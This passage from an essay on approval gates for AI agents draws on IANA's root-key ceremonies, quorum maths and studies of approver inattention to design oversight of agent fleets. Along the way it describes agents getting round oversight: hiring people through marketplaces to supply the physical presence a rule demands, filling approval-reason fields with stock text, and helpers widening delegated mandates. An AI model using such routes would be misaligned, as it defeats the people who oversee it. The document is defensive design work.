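3. One safe controller opens the safe that contains the security modules. A second controller opens another safe, which contains the crypto officers' deposit boxes. Nobody may hold the combinations to both safes.
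4. Each crypto officer, a volunteer from outside the organization, opens a box with a personal key while the administrator uses a guard key. The box contains a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag.
5. Three of the site's seven crypto officers provide their cards, and someone inserts them into the module one at a time to activate it.
6. The signing system loads Verisign's request. A Verisign representative reads out its hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, unless the system can verify the request from the previous one.
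7. The module signs. Staff then switch it off, seal the equipment and cards in new bags, and return everything to the safes before the participants leave.

Passwords add little to the arrangement's security. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard, and publishes it. Anyone who wants to misuse the root key has to get past the people, doors, safes and boxes. The policy also requires enough crypto officers to stay while the module is active, so they can see what it signs after they have handed over their cards.

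Anyone can follow the ceremonies through their published records. For the most recent one, in Culpeper on November 12, 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides the planned script, a copy annotated during the ceremony, footage from three cameras, the computer's logs, and the operating system it ran. According to the file names, the first signing run began 85 minutes after the scheduled start, and the fourth began 14 minutes after the first. The participants spent most of the afternoon checking who was about to sign and what they would be signing.

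IANA is replacing the root key, and the logs of the four runs cover one set of signatures to move the replacement forward, one to hold it where it is, and two to back out. The participants had therefore authorized several courses in advance, and the operators could back out without calling another meeting.

Each ceremony grants a standing approval with a fixed purpose and an expiry date. It normally produces signatures for one quarter, in nine slots of about ten days, and each signature is valid for no more than 21 days. Verisign can then publish the root zone every day without calling anyone back.

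### When a safe won't open

On February 11, 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, maintenance staff in El Segundo found that the lock on one of the safes had failed, so even the people with the combination couldn't open it. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) stated that the fault did not threaten the safe's contents.

IANA called a locksmith. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a participant's account, the job was supposed to take a few hours but took two days. The Register (2020) reports that the drilling took 20 hours, that IANA's staff guarded the site in shifts, and that this was the first delay to a ceremony in ten years. The participants held the ceremony on the evening of Saturday, February 15.

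The internet worked normally throughout because IANA's rules leave room for such a failure. Staff must schedule each ceremony at least 33 days before the new signatures are due to take effect. A second site also had a full set of equipment, and *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) raised the possibility of moving the ceremony there. A company that copied the safes and cards but held its ceremony the day before a deadline would have risked missing it.

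Two months later, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four of them sent in the keys to their deposit boxes and staff acted in their place. The plan was public and kept the internet's signatures valid, but it gave up the physical presence of outsiders. The alternative might have been worse, and an organization is better off deciding on such exceptions before it needs them.

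### Choosing *k* and *n*

A quorum of *k* out of *n* keyholders has to satisfy two demands that pull in opposite directions. Enough keyholders must be available when the company needs them, and it should be unlikely that enough of them are dishonest or have lost their keys to a thief. If each is available with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least *k* is

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *a*ⁱ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

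where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people from *n*. The same formula gives the chance that at least *k* are dishonest if *a* stands for the share of dishonest people. The table assumes 80% availability and 5% dishonesty.

| Quorum | Enough keyholders are available | Enough keyholders are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 0.73% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
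| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 0.38% |
| 5 of 7 | 85.2% | 0.0006% |

Adding spare keyholders without raising *k* makes the quorum easier to assemble, both for the company and for thieves. Requiring three of seven keyholders instead of two of five tolerates one more absence and means a thief must obtain one more key, but it takes two more keyholders and a third person at each meeting. Five of seven suits something that a company should hardly ever need. IANA uses it for the volunteers who hold pieces of a recovery key, which would decrypt the organization's backups if every security module failed.

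The usual way to split such a key uses school algebra. To require three holders, a computer picks a random curve *y* = *s* + *bx* + *cx*², where *s* is the secret, and gives each holder one point on it. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore *s*, but two points fit a curve for every possible *s*, so they reveal nothing about it. (Real systems use arithmetic in which values wrap around.) Splitting a key is useful for recovery, but combining the pieces puts the whole secret on one machine. For approving an agent's actions, it is simpler for the service to require *k* separate signatures over the same text. Each keyholder's secret then stays on their own device, and the record shows everyone who signed.

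These calculations assume that each keyholder's availability and honesty are independent of the others'. But a public holiday or a pandemic can make them all unavailable at once, and a shared employer can put pressure on all of them. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) puts the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of its trusted people are dishonest. This is correct if their dishonesty is independent. With two people eligible for each of the four staff roles in the ceremony, the chance is about one in three million. But if the operator pressured all its own staff into taking part, only the three volunteers could prevent misuse, and the chance would rise to 0.38%, or about one in 270.

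A large pool creates another problem when keyholders have to judge the request, because a requester who is refused can ask someone else. Suppose each of seven keyholders independently catches 80% of harmful requests. If the company picks three and a single refusal blocks the request, 0.8% of harmful requests get through. If the requester can keep asking until three of the seven agree, 14.8% get through. A refusal should therefore block the request for all keyholders until somebody has dealt with the reason, but an absent keyholder can be replaced. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says the organization tries to have at least four crypto officers present although three are enough, which covers illness or a broken card without anyone having to look for a more willing keyholder.

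### A ceremony for an agent fleet

Most approvals that need two keyholders don't need a ceremony. For a company that runs several hundred agents, the best candidate is a change to their outer limits, meaning the list of systems that any agent may ever reach, the action classes that need a keyholder, and the register of keyholders. A mistake there affects every agent at once, and the change can nearly always wait. With seven keyholders and a quorum of three, the procedure might look like this:

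1. A week ahead, the team that wants the change sends the keyholders the exact new text and the reason for it. The service that enforces the limits, which no agent can alter, generates a plain list of what agents could do afterwards that they can't do now.
2. An engineer from another team applies the new limits to a test system and tries to misuse them. The keyholders receive the results directly.
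3. On the day, three keyholders meet in a room with no agent-connected devices. An administrator follows a written script, a witness from outside the requesting team notes every deviation from it, and a camera records the meeting.
4. Each keyholder opens the text on a separate tablet reserved for approvals. Somebody reads its hash aloud, and all three compare it with their own screens.
5. Each writes down "approve" or "refuse" before any discussion. One refusal ends the meeting, and the reason goes to whoever oversees the keyholders.
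6. If all three approve, each signs the text with a security key. They also sign an order to restore the old limits, which any one person on call can use later.
7. The service checks for three signatures from different people and waits a day before it applies the change. The new limits expire after 90 days unless another ceremony renews them.
8. The company stores the script, the recording and the logs where an auditor can read them and no agent can edit them.

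If six people attend for two hours at $100 an hour, the meeting costs $1,200. Preparation may well double that, but four such meetings a year would still cost less than one engineer's monthly salary. The bigger danger is that keyholders who have to meet every week to approve small adjustments will stop reading them. If they have to meet that often, the outer limits are probably too narrow.

The script needs as much care as the devices. It should specify what happens if a tablet fails, a hash doesn't match or somebody has to leave, because people tend to improvise when colleagues are waiting. Under IANA's procedure, the administrator decides how to handle an unplanned event after consulting the internal witness, and the staff document it as an incident. For an agent fleet, the script should require the meeting to end whenever a hash doesn't match.

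### Who appoints the keyholders

If the chief executive chooses all seven keyholders and can dismiss any of them, approval by a quorum of three may amount to one person's decision. IANA tries to avoid this by requiring crypto officers to have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. They are volunteers from the technical community, and no contract obliges them to attend. ICANN still appoints them, and according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025), it named eight new representatives from four continents in November 2025.

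The volunteers can delay a ceremony, and they could object publicly if they thought something improper was happening, but they can't permanently prevent IANA from using the root key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes if too few crypto officers are available and the signatures are about to expire. Staff must film the drilling and create signed statements about what they did.

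That is probably right for the internet, because expired signatures on the root zone would cause trouble for users everywhere, and a few volunteers shouldn't be able to cause that by staying at home. But an agent fleet that doesn't get wider permissions carries on under the old ones. A company can therefore give its keyholders a real veto over loosening permissions, and it doesn't need a way to override them.

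Some keyholders will be tempted to use their veto for unrelated purposes. A security chief might block a rival's project, or a group of engineers might withhold their signatures during a pay dispute. The rule can limit this by letting keyholders approve or refuse changes but not propose them, and by requiring a written reason for each refusal. Fixed, staggered terms of two or three years also help. If any three of seven keyholders can approve a change and no single refusal is final, five would have to withhold approval to block it. Where one refusal is enough, the company needs someone to hear disputes, such as a board committee.

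The committee should be able to replace a keyholder who acts in bad faith, but the replacement's approval shouldn't count toward a request that is already pending. Otherwise management could get its way by removing whoever refused, much as the Air Force removed Hering. The committee is also a better choice than the chief executive to appoint the original keyholders. It should choose them from several departments and include at least one or two people from outside the company. An outsider will know less about the agents and need more help to judge a request, but is the most likely of the seven to refuse when everyone else is eager to finish, because an outsider's salary doesn't depend on the answer.

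## Keeping approvers attentive

An independent keyholder who is free to refuse still has to notice that something is wrong. The calculations so far use an approver catch rate of either 13.6%, which comes from an experiment, or 80%, which is a target. Nobody seems to have shown people reaching 80% when they approve agents' actions one after another.

### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they handled permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same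 commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most prompts are for harmless commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But people also reject plans over matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans.

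The testers had no stake in the code, which probably matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) cites an older experiment in which a banking website showed increasingly alarming signs of danger. Two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign, but only a third of those using their own passwords did. Engineers guarding their own company's backups might therefore do much better than 13.6%.

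Having something to lose doesn't guarantee care, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. For six of the seven kinds, developers whose systems could injure people if they failed reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. These results are self-reported, from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, but they give no sign that high stakes alone keep approvers attentive.

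Anthropic was also testing its own product on commands it chose, and its customers get more done when fewer prompts interrupt them. The automated check did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases described earlier, missing 17% instead of 11%. Two independent tests found much higher catch rates for people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied commands against the clock. Over about 40,000 runs, the average player caught two thirds of the threats.

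The three tests differ in many ways. For instance, the game's players knew they were looking for threats, and Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions. The most notable difference is how common bad requests were. They made up 39% of Yan's simulated day and 34% of the commands in the game, while Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session. Real approvers of high-stakes actions will meet them far less often than that.

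Anthropic acknowledges in its earlier post on auto mode that switching to it may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes production changes. Both positions are consistent with the experiment, which measured prompts that interrupt other work. Setting aside fifteen minutes to review one request is a different task, and Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for it.

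### Habituation and rare targets

Two mechanisms probably explain most of what the testers missed. The first is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated event that has no consequences. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe how people who ignore warnings and come to no harm start responding automatically, even when the message has changed. In one study they cite, most people clicked "OK" on a warning whether it was real or fake.

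Users easily become habituated to an agent's approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

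*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a preliminary study of 12 people that users often don't notice lapses in their oversight of an agent. The sample is tiny, but if the finding holds, asking approvers whether they are paying attention won't reveal much.

The second mechanism is that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when the targets are equally easy to see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with images loosely resembling airport checkpoint X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with pictures of everyday objects, some of which included a tool. Miss rates were 10% when half the pictures had a tool, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when one in fifty did. They rose even though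 Fleck and Mitroff had warned participants that tools would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers mixed into their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when many of the scans contained one. People may miss very rare targets much more often. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

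Rarity mostly changes what people decide, and has little effect on what they can see. Researchers separate the two with a pair of measures. If *H* is the share of targets that people report, *F* is the share of harmless images that they wrongly report, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

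Sensitivity (*d′*) is the ability to tell a target from everything else. The criterion (*c*) is how much evidence somebody wants before reporting one. In Fleck and Mitroff's averages, the hit rate *H* fell from 90% to 69% as tools became rare, while the false-alarm rate *F* fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. Sensitivity was therefore about 3.7 in both cases, but the criterion rose from 0.6 to 1.4. People could tell tools from other objects as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one.

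Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 29 publications, with a large shift in the criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the published average may be too high, but the direction of the shift isn't in much doubt.

This suggests that training approvers to recognize dangerous commands will help less than one might hope. An approver may recognize the command and still decide that it must be fine because it always has been. Trying harder is no cure either, as Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people for finding rare targets reduces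 the effect, but that rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

These miss rates come from people scanning pictures, so they don't carry over directly to people reading requests to delete a database. But harmful orders are rarer than the targets in almost any laboratory study. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used targets in 2% to 5% of trials. If a company deletes backups once a week and one order in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, its keyholders will see a harmful order about once every 190 years.

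### Whether a touch restores attention

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether people catch more harmful requests when they must touch a security key than when they click. Requiring a touch might interrupt the habit of clicking, or it might become just as automatic.

The closest evidence comes from the third experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. They repeatedly showed people the same on-screen message, which included an unimportant field, and then put essential information in that field. Some versions made people do something before continuing, such as waiting for the field's text to appear, dragging the mouse across it or retyping it. People who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision when the message changed.

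The versions that made people drag or type led them through the information they needed. Touching a key doesn't, because the gesture is the same for a harmless request and a disastrous one, and the key is often far from the text. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) notes a similar problem among cryptocurrency wallet users, many of whom routinely click through signing prompts even though each signature can move money they won't get back.

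So a touch will probably become a reflex for anyone who does it often, especially someone who already touches a key to log in several times a day. A company can make this less likely by giving keyholders a separate key for approvals, kept in a drawer, and by having them type the name of the database or the amount of the payment before the key will respond. It can also run the missing experiment itself, by planting harmful-looking requests that the service never carries out and comparing how many people catch when they approve by click and by touch. To tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence, it would need about 80 planted requests for each method.

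### An attention budget

Attention is easier to protect if the company decides how much of it to spend before deciding which actions to gate. If agents take *N* actions a day, a share *g* of them go to a person, and each takes *t* minutes to review, the daily cost in minutes is

*N* × *g* × *t*.

Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day and a proper review takes three minutes. Sending 1% of them to people produces 500 requests, which take 25 hours to review. That is more than three people could do in an eight-hour day without a break. Sending 0.02% produces ten requests, which take 30 minutes.

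It is better to start with the time available for review. If the company can spare *B* minutes a day, the largest share of requests it can send to people is *B*/(*N* × *t*). An hour a day is enough for 20 three-minute reviews or four fifteen-minute ones. If the number of agents doubles, the company has to halve the share or find more reviewers. Without such a rule, the time spent on each request will shrink without anyone noticing.

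The review budget should go first to the action classes where a minute of review prevents the most harm. By the earlier figures, a minute spent reviewing an order to delete backups is worth about $133, and a minute spent reviewing a routine edit is worth about 3 cents. Action classes that the budget doesn't cover should go to an automated check, or the agent should lose the ability to perform them.

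The rule also has to specify what happens on a day with 40 requests instead of 10. The extra requests should wait or go to another approver who has time left, because the budget exists to keep approvers from rushing.

Cutting the number of requests doesn't make people attentive by itself. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules in advance, which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11. They approved 67% of the excessive actions that still reached them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The comparison is imperfect, because people in the first group saw an action only if their own rules required a prompt. Still, fewer prompts didn't bring more scrutiny, perhaps because writing the rules made people feel protected. The time saved has to go into longer reviews with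 better evidence.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Asking approvers to judge a whole piece of work is one way to get longer reviews. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. It also notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative form. Moving a customer database might take 40 commands that mean little individually. A plan can include the database's name, the order of the steps, the expected downtime and how to reverse the move, and somebody who knows the system can judge it in ten minutes.

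It is encouraging that approvers rejected 39% of plans and only 3% of prompts, but no experiment has planted dangerous plans to measure how many of them approvers catch. Approving a plan also helps only if the service compares each later command with the plan and stops anything outside it. Approvers will skim a plan that takes an hour to read, so four shorter plans would work better.

Approvers also need something concrete to inspect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This doesn't prove that the comparison made them careful, since careful people may be more likely to look at it, but it is easy to provide.

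### Waiting periods, written reasons and rotation

The evidence on waiting periods depends on when the wait comes. Making people wait before they answer has done little to help them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also raised the number of false alarms.

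Waiting after an approver answers, so that they can correct a mistake, looks more promising. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants change their previous answer. When the tools they were looking for were rare, this group missed 27% of them at first, but only 10% after corrections. They had often seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit, and realized their mistake just afterward.

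An approval gate can use this by holding an approved action for about ten minutes, during which the approver can withdraw the approval without giving a reason. A ten-minute delay matters little for a deletion that has already waited a week. The hold catches slips but not misjudgments. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hasty responses explain many of the cancers that radiologists miss, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the study's participants took less than three seconds per picture. The hold will likewise add less when approvers spend longer on each request.

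No study appears to have tested written reasons for approving an agent's actions. The retyping experiment suggests they can help if writing them forces the approver to look something up. A "Reason for approval" field will soon fill with stock answers such as "routine maintenance", some written by an agent. A better form asks for a fact that the request doesn't contain, such as when someone last restored the remaining backup. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues disabled pasting for the same purpose.

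The case for rotating approvers is also indirect. If the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test reflects fatigue, a fresh approver should do better than a tired one. Players in the browser game also missed more threats towards the end of a run, although they were running out of time. But participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment were offered a break every 200 pictures and still missed 31% of the rare tools, and rest doesn't make a rare event seem more likely. For a team that handles ten requests a day, rotation is useful mainly because it stops one person from becoming the colleague who approves everything.

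### Planted requests

Airports have a partial answer to the same problem. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

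Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for rare letters, and in some blocks the researchers added trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, students found 68% of the real targets without the planted ones and 76% with them. The improvement seems to come from believing targets are more common, since it didn't depend on telling students how they had done.

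But when every planted trial contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise concludes that adding unimportant targets is a poor way to stop people from missing important ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into mammography work did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieves. Planted requests therefore improve attention only modestly. They are more useful for measuring a company's catch rate, which it has no other practical way to learn before something goes wrong.

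For a company whose approvers see ten requests a day, one planted request each working day would add three minutes. That is a lighter dose than the students got, since a quarter or so of their trials were planted, so the effect on attention may be smaller. A few precautions make the test safe and informative:

- The service must be unable to carry out a planted request. An approver who misses it will produce a valid signature on a harmful order, so the service should cancel the request's random number before sending it.
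- The requests should cover every action class that needs a person. Some should look wrong at a glance, while others should look normal until the approver checks the evidence, for instance a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday.
- Somebody outside the approvers' team should write them, and no agent should be able to read the list.
- After a refusal, the approver should hear at once that it was a test, so nobody investigates an incident that didn't happen. The team can go through the misses at the end of the week.

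The service shouldn't follow every real approval with a message that all went well. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each trial was associated with a larger shift in the criterion, presumably because people were repeatedly told that nothing was wrong.

### When to redesign the gate

The catch rate is the number of planted requests refused divided by the number sent. A small sample can mislead: if approvers catch 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If they catch 40 of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. Sending 50 planted requests takes ten weeks at one per working day. Few approvers will see enough of them to be scored fairly as individuals, so the company should judge the gate as a whole.

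The cost test from earlier is a poor guide to an acceptable score, since the gate on deleting backups would pass it with a catch rate of just 1%. The company should base the threshold for a redesign on the catch rate it assumed when it decided to rely on people, which here is 80%.

A workable rule is to redesign the gate if approvers catch 34 or fewer of 50 planted requests. A team that normally catches 80% would score that low only about 3% of the time, while a team that normally catches 60% would do so about 90% of the time. Catching four or fewer of the first ten should be enough to justify redesigning the gate without waiting ten weeks, since a team at 80% would score that low less than 1% of the time. Approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would almost certainly fail this first check.

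The company should also count how often approvers refuse genuine, harmless requests, because an approver who refuses everything will catch every threat. In the browser game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Almost half blocked a routine command that deletes old build files. If approvers refuse that many safe requests, their colleagues will soon start working around them.

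If the gate fails, the company should first change what approvers see, then how many requests they get and how long they have for each. Disciplining whoever missed the test is mostly useless because people have little control over the effect. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. They recommend giving people oversight only along with the time, training, authority and expertise to make it work. If approvers do no better on the next 50 planted requests after a redesign, people are the wrong safeguard for that action class, and the company should stop its agents from taking the action or limit the damage it can do.

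## Keeping delegation from emptying the rule

Planted requests measure how well approvers judge the requests they see, but not how many actions no longer reach an approver. A company's approvers could catch 90% of planted requests to delete backups while most real deletions run under a permission someone gave months earlier. Delegation is the usual cause. Approvers hand their decisions to a colleague or a saved setting, agents pass work to other agents, and one approval ends up covering hundreds of steps. These practices save time and don't require bad faith, so a rule can lose most of its effect without anyone deciding to change it.

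An auditor can detect much of this by checking whether each gated action in the log of the service that carries it out has a matching fresh approval. If the service deleted 40 backups last quarter and only 12 of those deletions have an approval, the other 28 went ahead on some other authority. The count of actions has to come from the service, because the approval system records only the requests sent to it.

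### Lent keys and saved permissions

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can do most of what a command can. By those figures, almost every user with a rule had a broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about a percentage point a week. 62% of users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

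These figures come from everyday coding, where most commands are harmless, so keyholders may be more careful with backups. But the figures show that people tend to turn off prompts that take up their time when they can. For actions that need a keyholder, someone else should therefore have to agree to any standing approval, and the service should enforce the approval's limits and expiry date.

An auditor should check saved settings as well as those in force. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, but the rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the user switches to another mode. A company could therefore pass an inspection in auto mode, then switch modes and restore its broad standing approvals. The most useful numbers to track are the share of each action class that ran under standing approvals and the age of the oldest approval.

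Approvals given in advance are harder to spot because each has a valid signature. A keyholder going on holiday may sign all of next week's requests on Friday, before anyone knows whether they will still make sense. A long gap between the signature and the action is a sign of this. The service can prevent such approvals by asking for a signature only when an action is ready to run, and by canceling any approval not used that day, except where the rule itself sets a waiting period.

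Lending a key is an old way around a presence requirement, which is why American rules require prescribers to keep sole possession of their tokens. Auditors can look for approvals made while the key's owner was on leave, or from a building the owner hadn't entered. Requiring a fingerprint instead of a PIN for each approval stops most lending. But people usually lend keys because the work can't wait and the owner is away, so a company that forbids lending should also pay for deputies. If each keyholder is available 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, a lone keyholder is unavailable for one request in five. With one deputy, nobody is available for one request in 25, and with two deputies, for one in 125.

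### The missile crews of 2013

Severe penalties and obvious stakes don't prevent shortcuts by themselves. In 2013, two American missile crews each left the blast door of their underground launch center open while one of the crew's two officers napped, according to the Associated Press' *Air Force Officers Trusted With Nuke Launch Keys Left Blast Door Open*. The Air Force allowed one officer to sleep during a 24-hour shift only if the door was closed. When it was open, both had to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act. The duty roster would have shown two officers throughout, although only one was awake to notice an intruder.

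At a base in Montana, a maintenance worker found the deputy commander asleep and reported it. The deputy denied it at first, and later said that her commander had encouraged her to lie. At a base in North Dakota, one officer admitted doing the same thing a few times before without getting caught. The Air Force knew of no other disciplinary cases for open doors in at least two years, but officials told the Associated Press that crews had broken the rule many more times. Disciplinary records are therefore a poor measure of how often people follow a rule.

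The general responsible for the missiles called this a problem of discipline rather than training, but that is only part of the explanation. The door was partly meant to protect crews from a Soviet attack that few of them still feared, and any intruder would already have had to get past a guarded elevator shaft. The Air Force could fairly reply that these other safeguards kept the missiles secure. A separate Associated Press story (2013) mentions a survey in which members of the missile force complained of poor leadership and dead-end careers.

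Keyholders at a company are in a similar position, since the disaster they guard against may never happen and other safeguards make their part seem unnecessary. An auditor can't tell from a log of signatures that one of two keyholders was asleep, or had left the room and let a colleague touch both keys. The auditor should sometimes turn up unannounced, because in Montana it took a visitor to discover the problem.

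### Whose touch it was

A rule that requires a person's physical involvement is weaker than it used to be, because an agent with a budget can pay for it. The online marketplace RentAHuman says on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, that AI agents can now hire people in the real world and that the site has more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor reported in February 2026 that an agent helping to run a convention had paid someone to deliver beer after noticing that supplies were low.

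Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 job listings on the site and found that 32.7% had arrived through channels meant for software. This doesn't prove that agents wrote them, since people can use those channels too. The count would also miss agents that posted through a web browser, because they would be counted as people. The site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. Some listings sought people to impersonate someone else. The median pay across all listings was $25.

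The study covers only two weeks at a new company, where workers had filled very few of the positions, and most of the jobs had nothing to do with approval gates. Even so, companies can no longer assume that an agent cannot bring a person to a device. A hired worker may not know what the job is for and may have no reason to refuse it.

The rule should therefore require someone on a list of named keyholders to be present. Where the device can't identify people, as with a computer's startup prompt, a guard or colleague has to check the person against the list. The auditor can look for approvals without a fingerprint or PIN check, and for site visits that don't match the door log. Reception staff should also confirm each technician's or courier's visit with the employee who supposedly ordered it, since an agent with access to the company's booking system can book a genuine technician.

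### Mandates that can only get narrower

Agents often split a job among other agents. If the first agent shares its login, each helper can do everything the first one can, and the log shows a single actor. Giving each helper its own signed mandate, like the one Dana signed for publishing a package, avoids both problems.

In Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, an agent may pass on part of its task only if its own mandate allows this. The helper's mandate may not add services or actions, and it may not expire later than the original. The helper also needs its own key, with at least the minimum hardware protection that the original mandate requires. If *P* is the original mandate and *C* is the helper's, the main conditions are

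services(*C*) ⊆ services(*P*), actions(*C*) ⊆ actions(*P*), expiry(*C*) ≤ expiry(*P*),

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies similar conditions to the kinds of data an agent may use and the places it may send them. In its example, an agent that summarizes confidential contracts may hire a second agent to format the summary and show it to the user. If it tries to let the formatter send data to an outside web address as well, the system rejects the mandate before the formatter receives any work.

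For a rule on physical presence, the requirement to ask a person must still apply after delegation. Ganesan's list of what may only narrow omits this requirement, but *Mandato* (2026), another design for signed mandates, includes it, so an action that needed confirmation under the original mandate can't become automatic under a later one. The service also has to check every signature in the chain and check that no mandate widens the one before it, since the last mandate could look valid even if somebody widened an earlier one.

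Limits on amounts must also apply to the combined total across an agent's helpers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. If that agent passes the same limit to five helpers, none of them has more authority than the agent had, but together they could trade $250,000. To prevent this, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that the combined budgets of helpers working at the same time not exceed what remains of the first agent's budget. It also requires the system to update the balance in a single step, so that two helpers can't spend the same money at once. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the idea to other totals, including irreversible effects. These ceilings can only fall as work passes down the chain, and the surrounding system keeps the count instead of the agents.

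Sometimes a helper needs more authority than the first agent had. *The Agent Operating System* sends such requests to an independent authority for a new grant. For high-stakes actions, that authority should be a keyholder. Because somebody may cancel a mandate while a helper is disconnected, the paper also recommends that high-risk permissions be short-lived and require an online check. If a permission lasts ten minutes at a time, a service that misses the cancellation will accept the helper's orders for at most ten more minutes.

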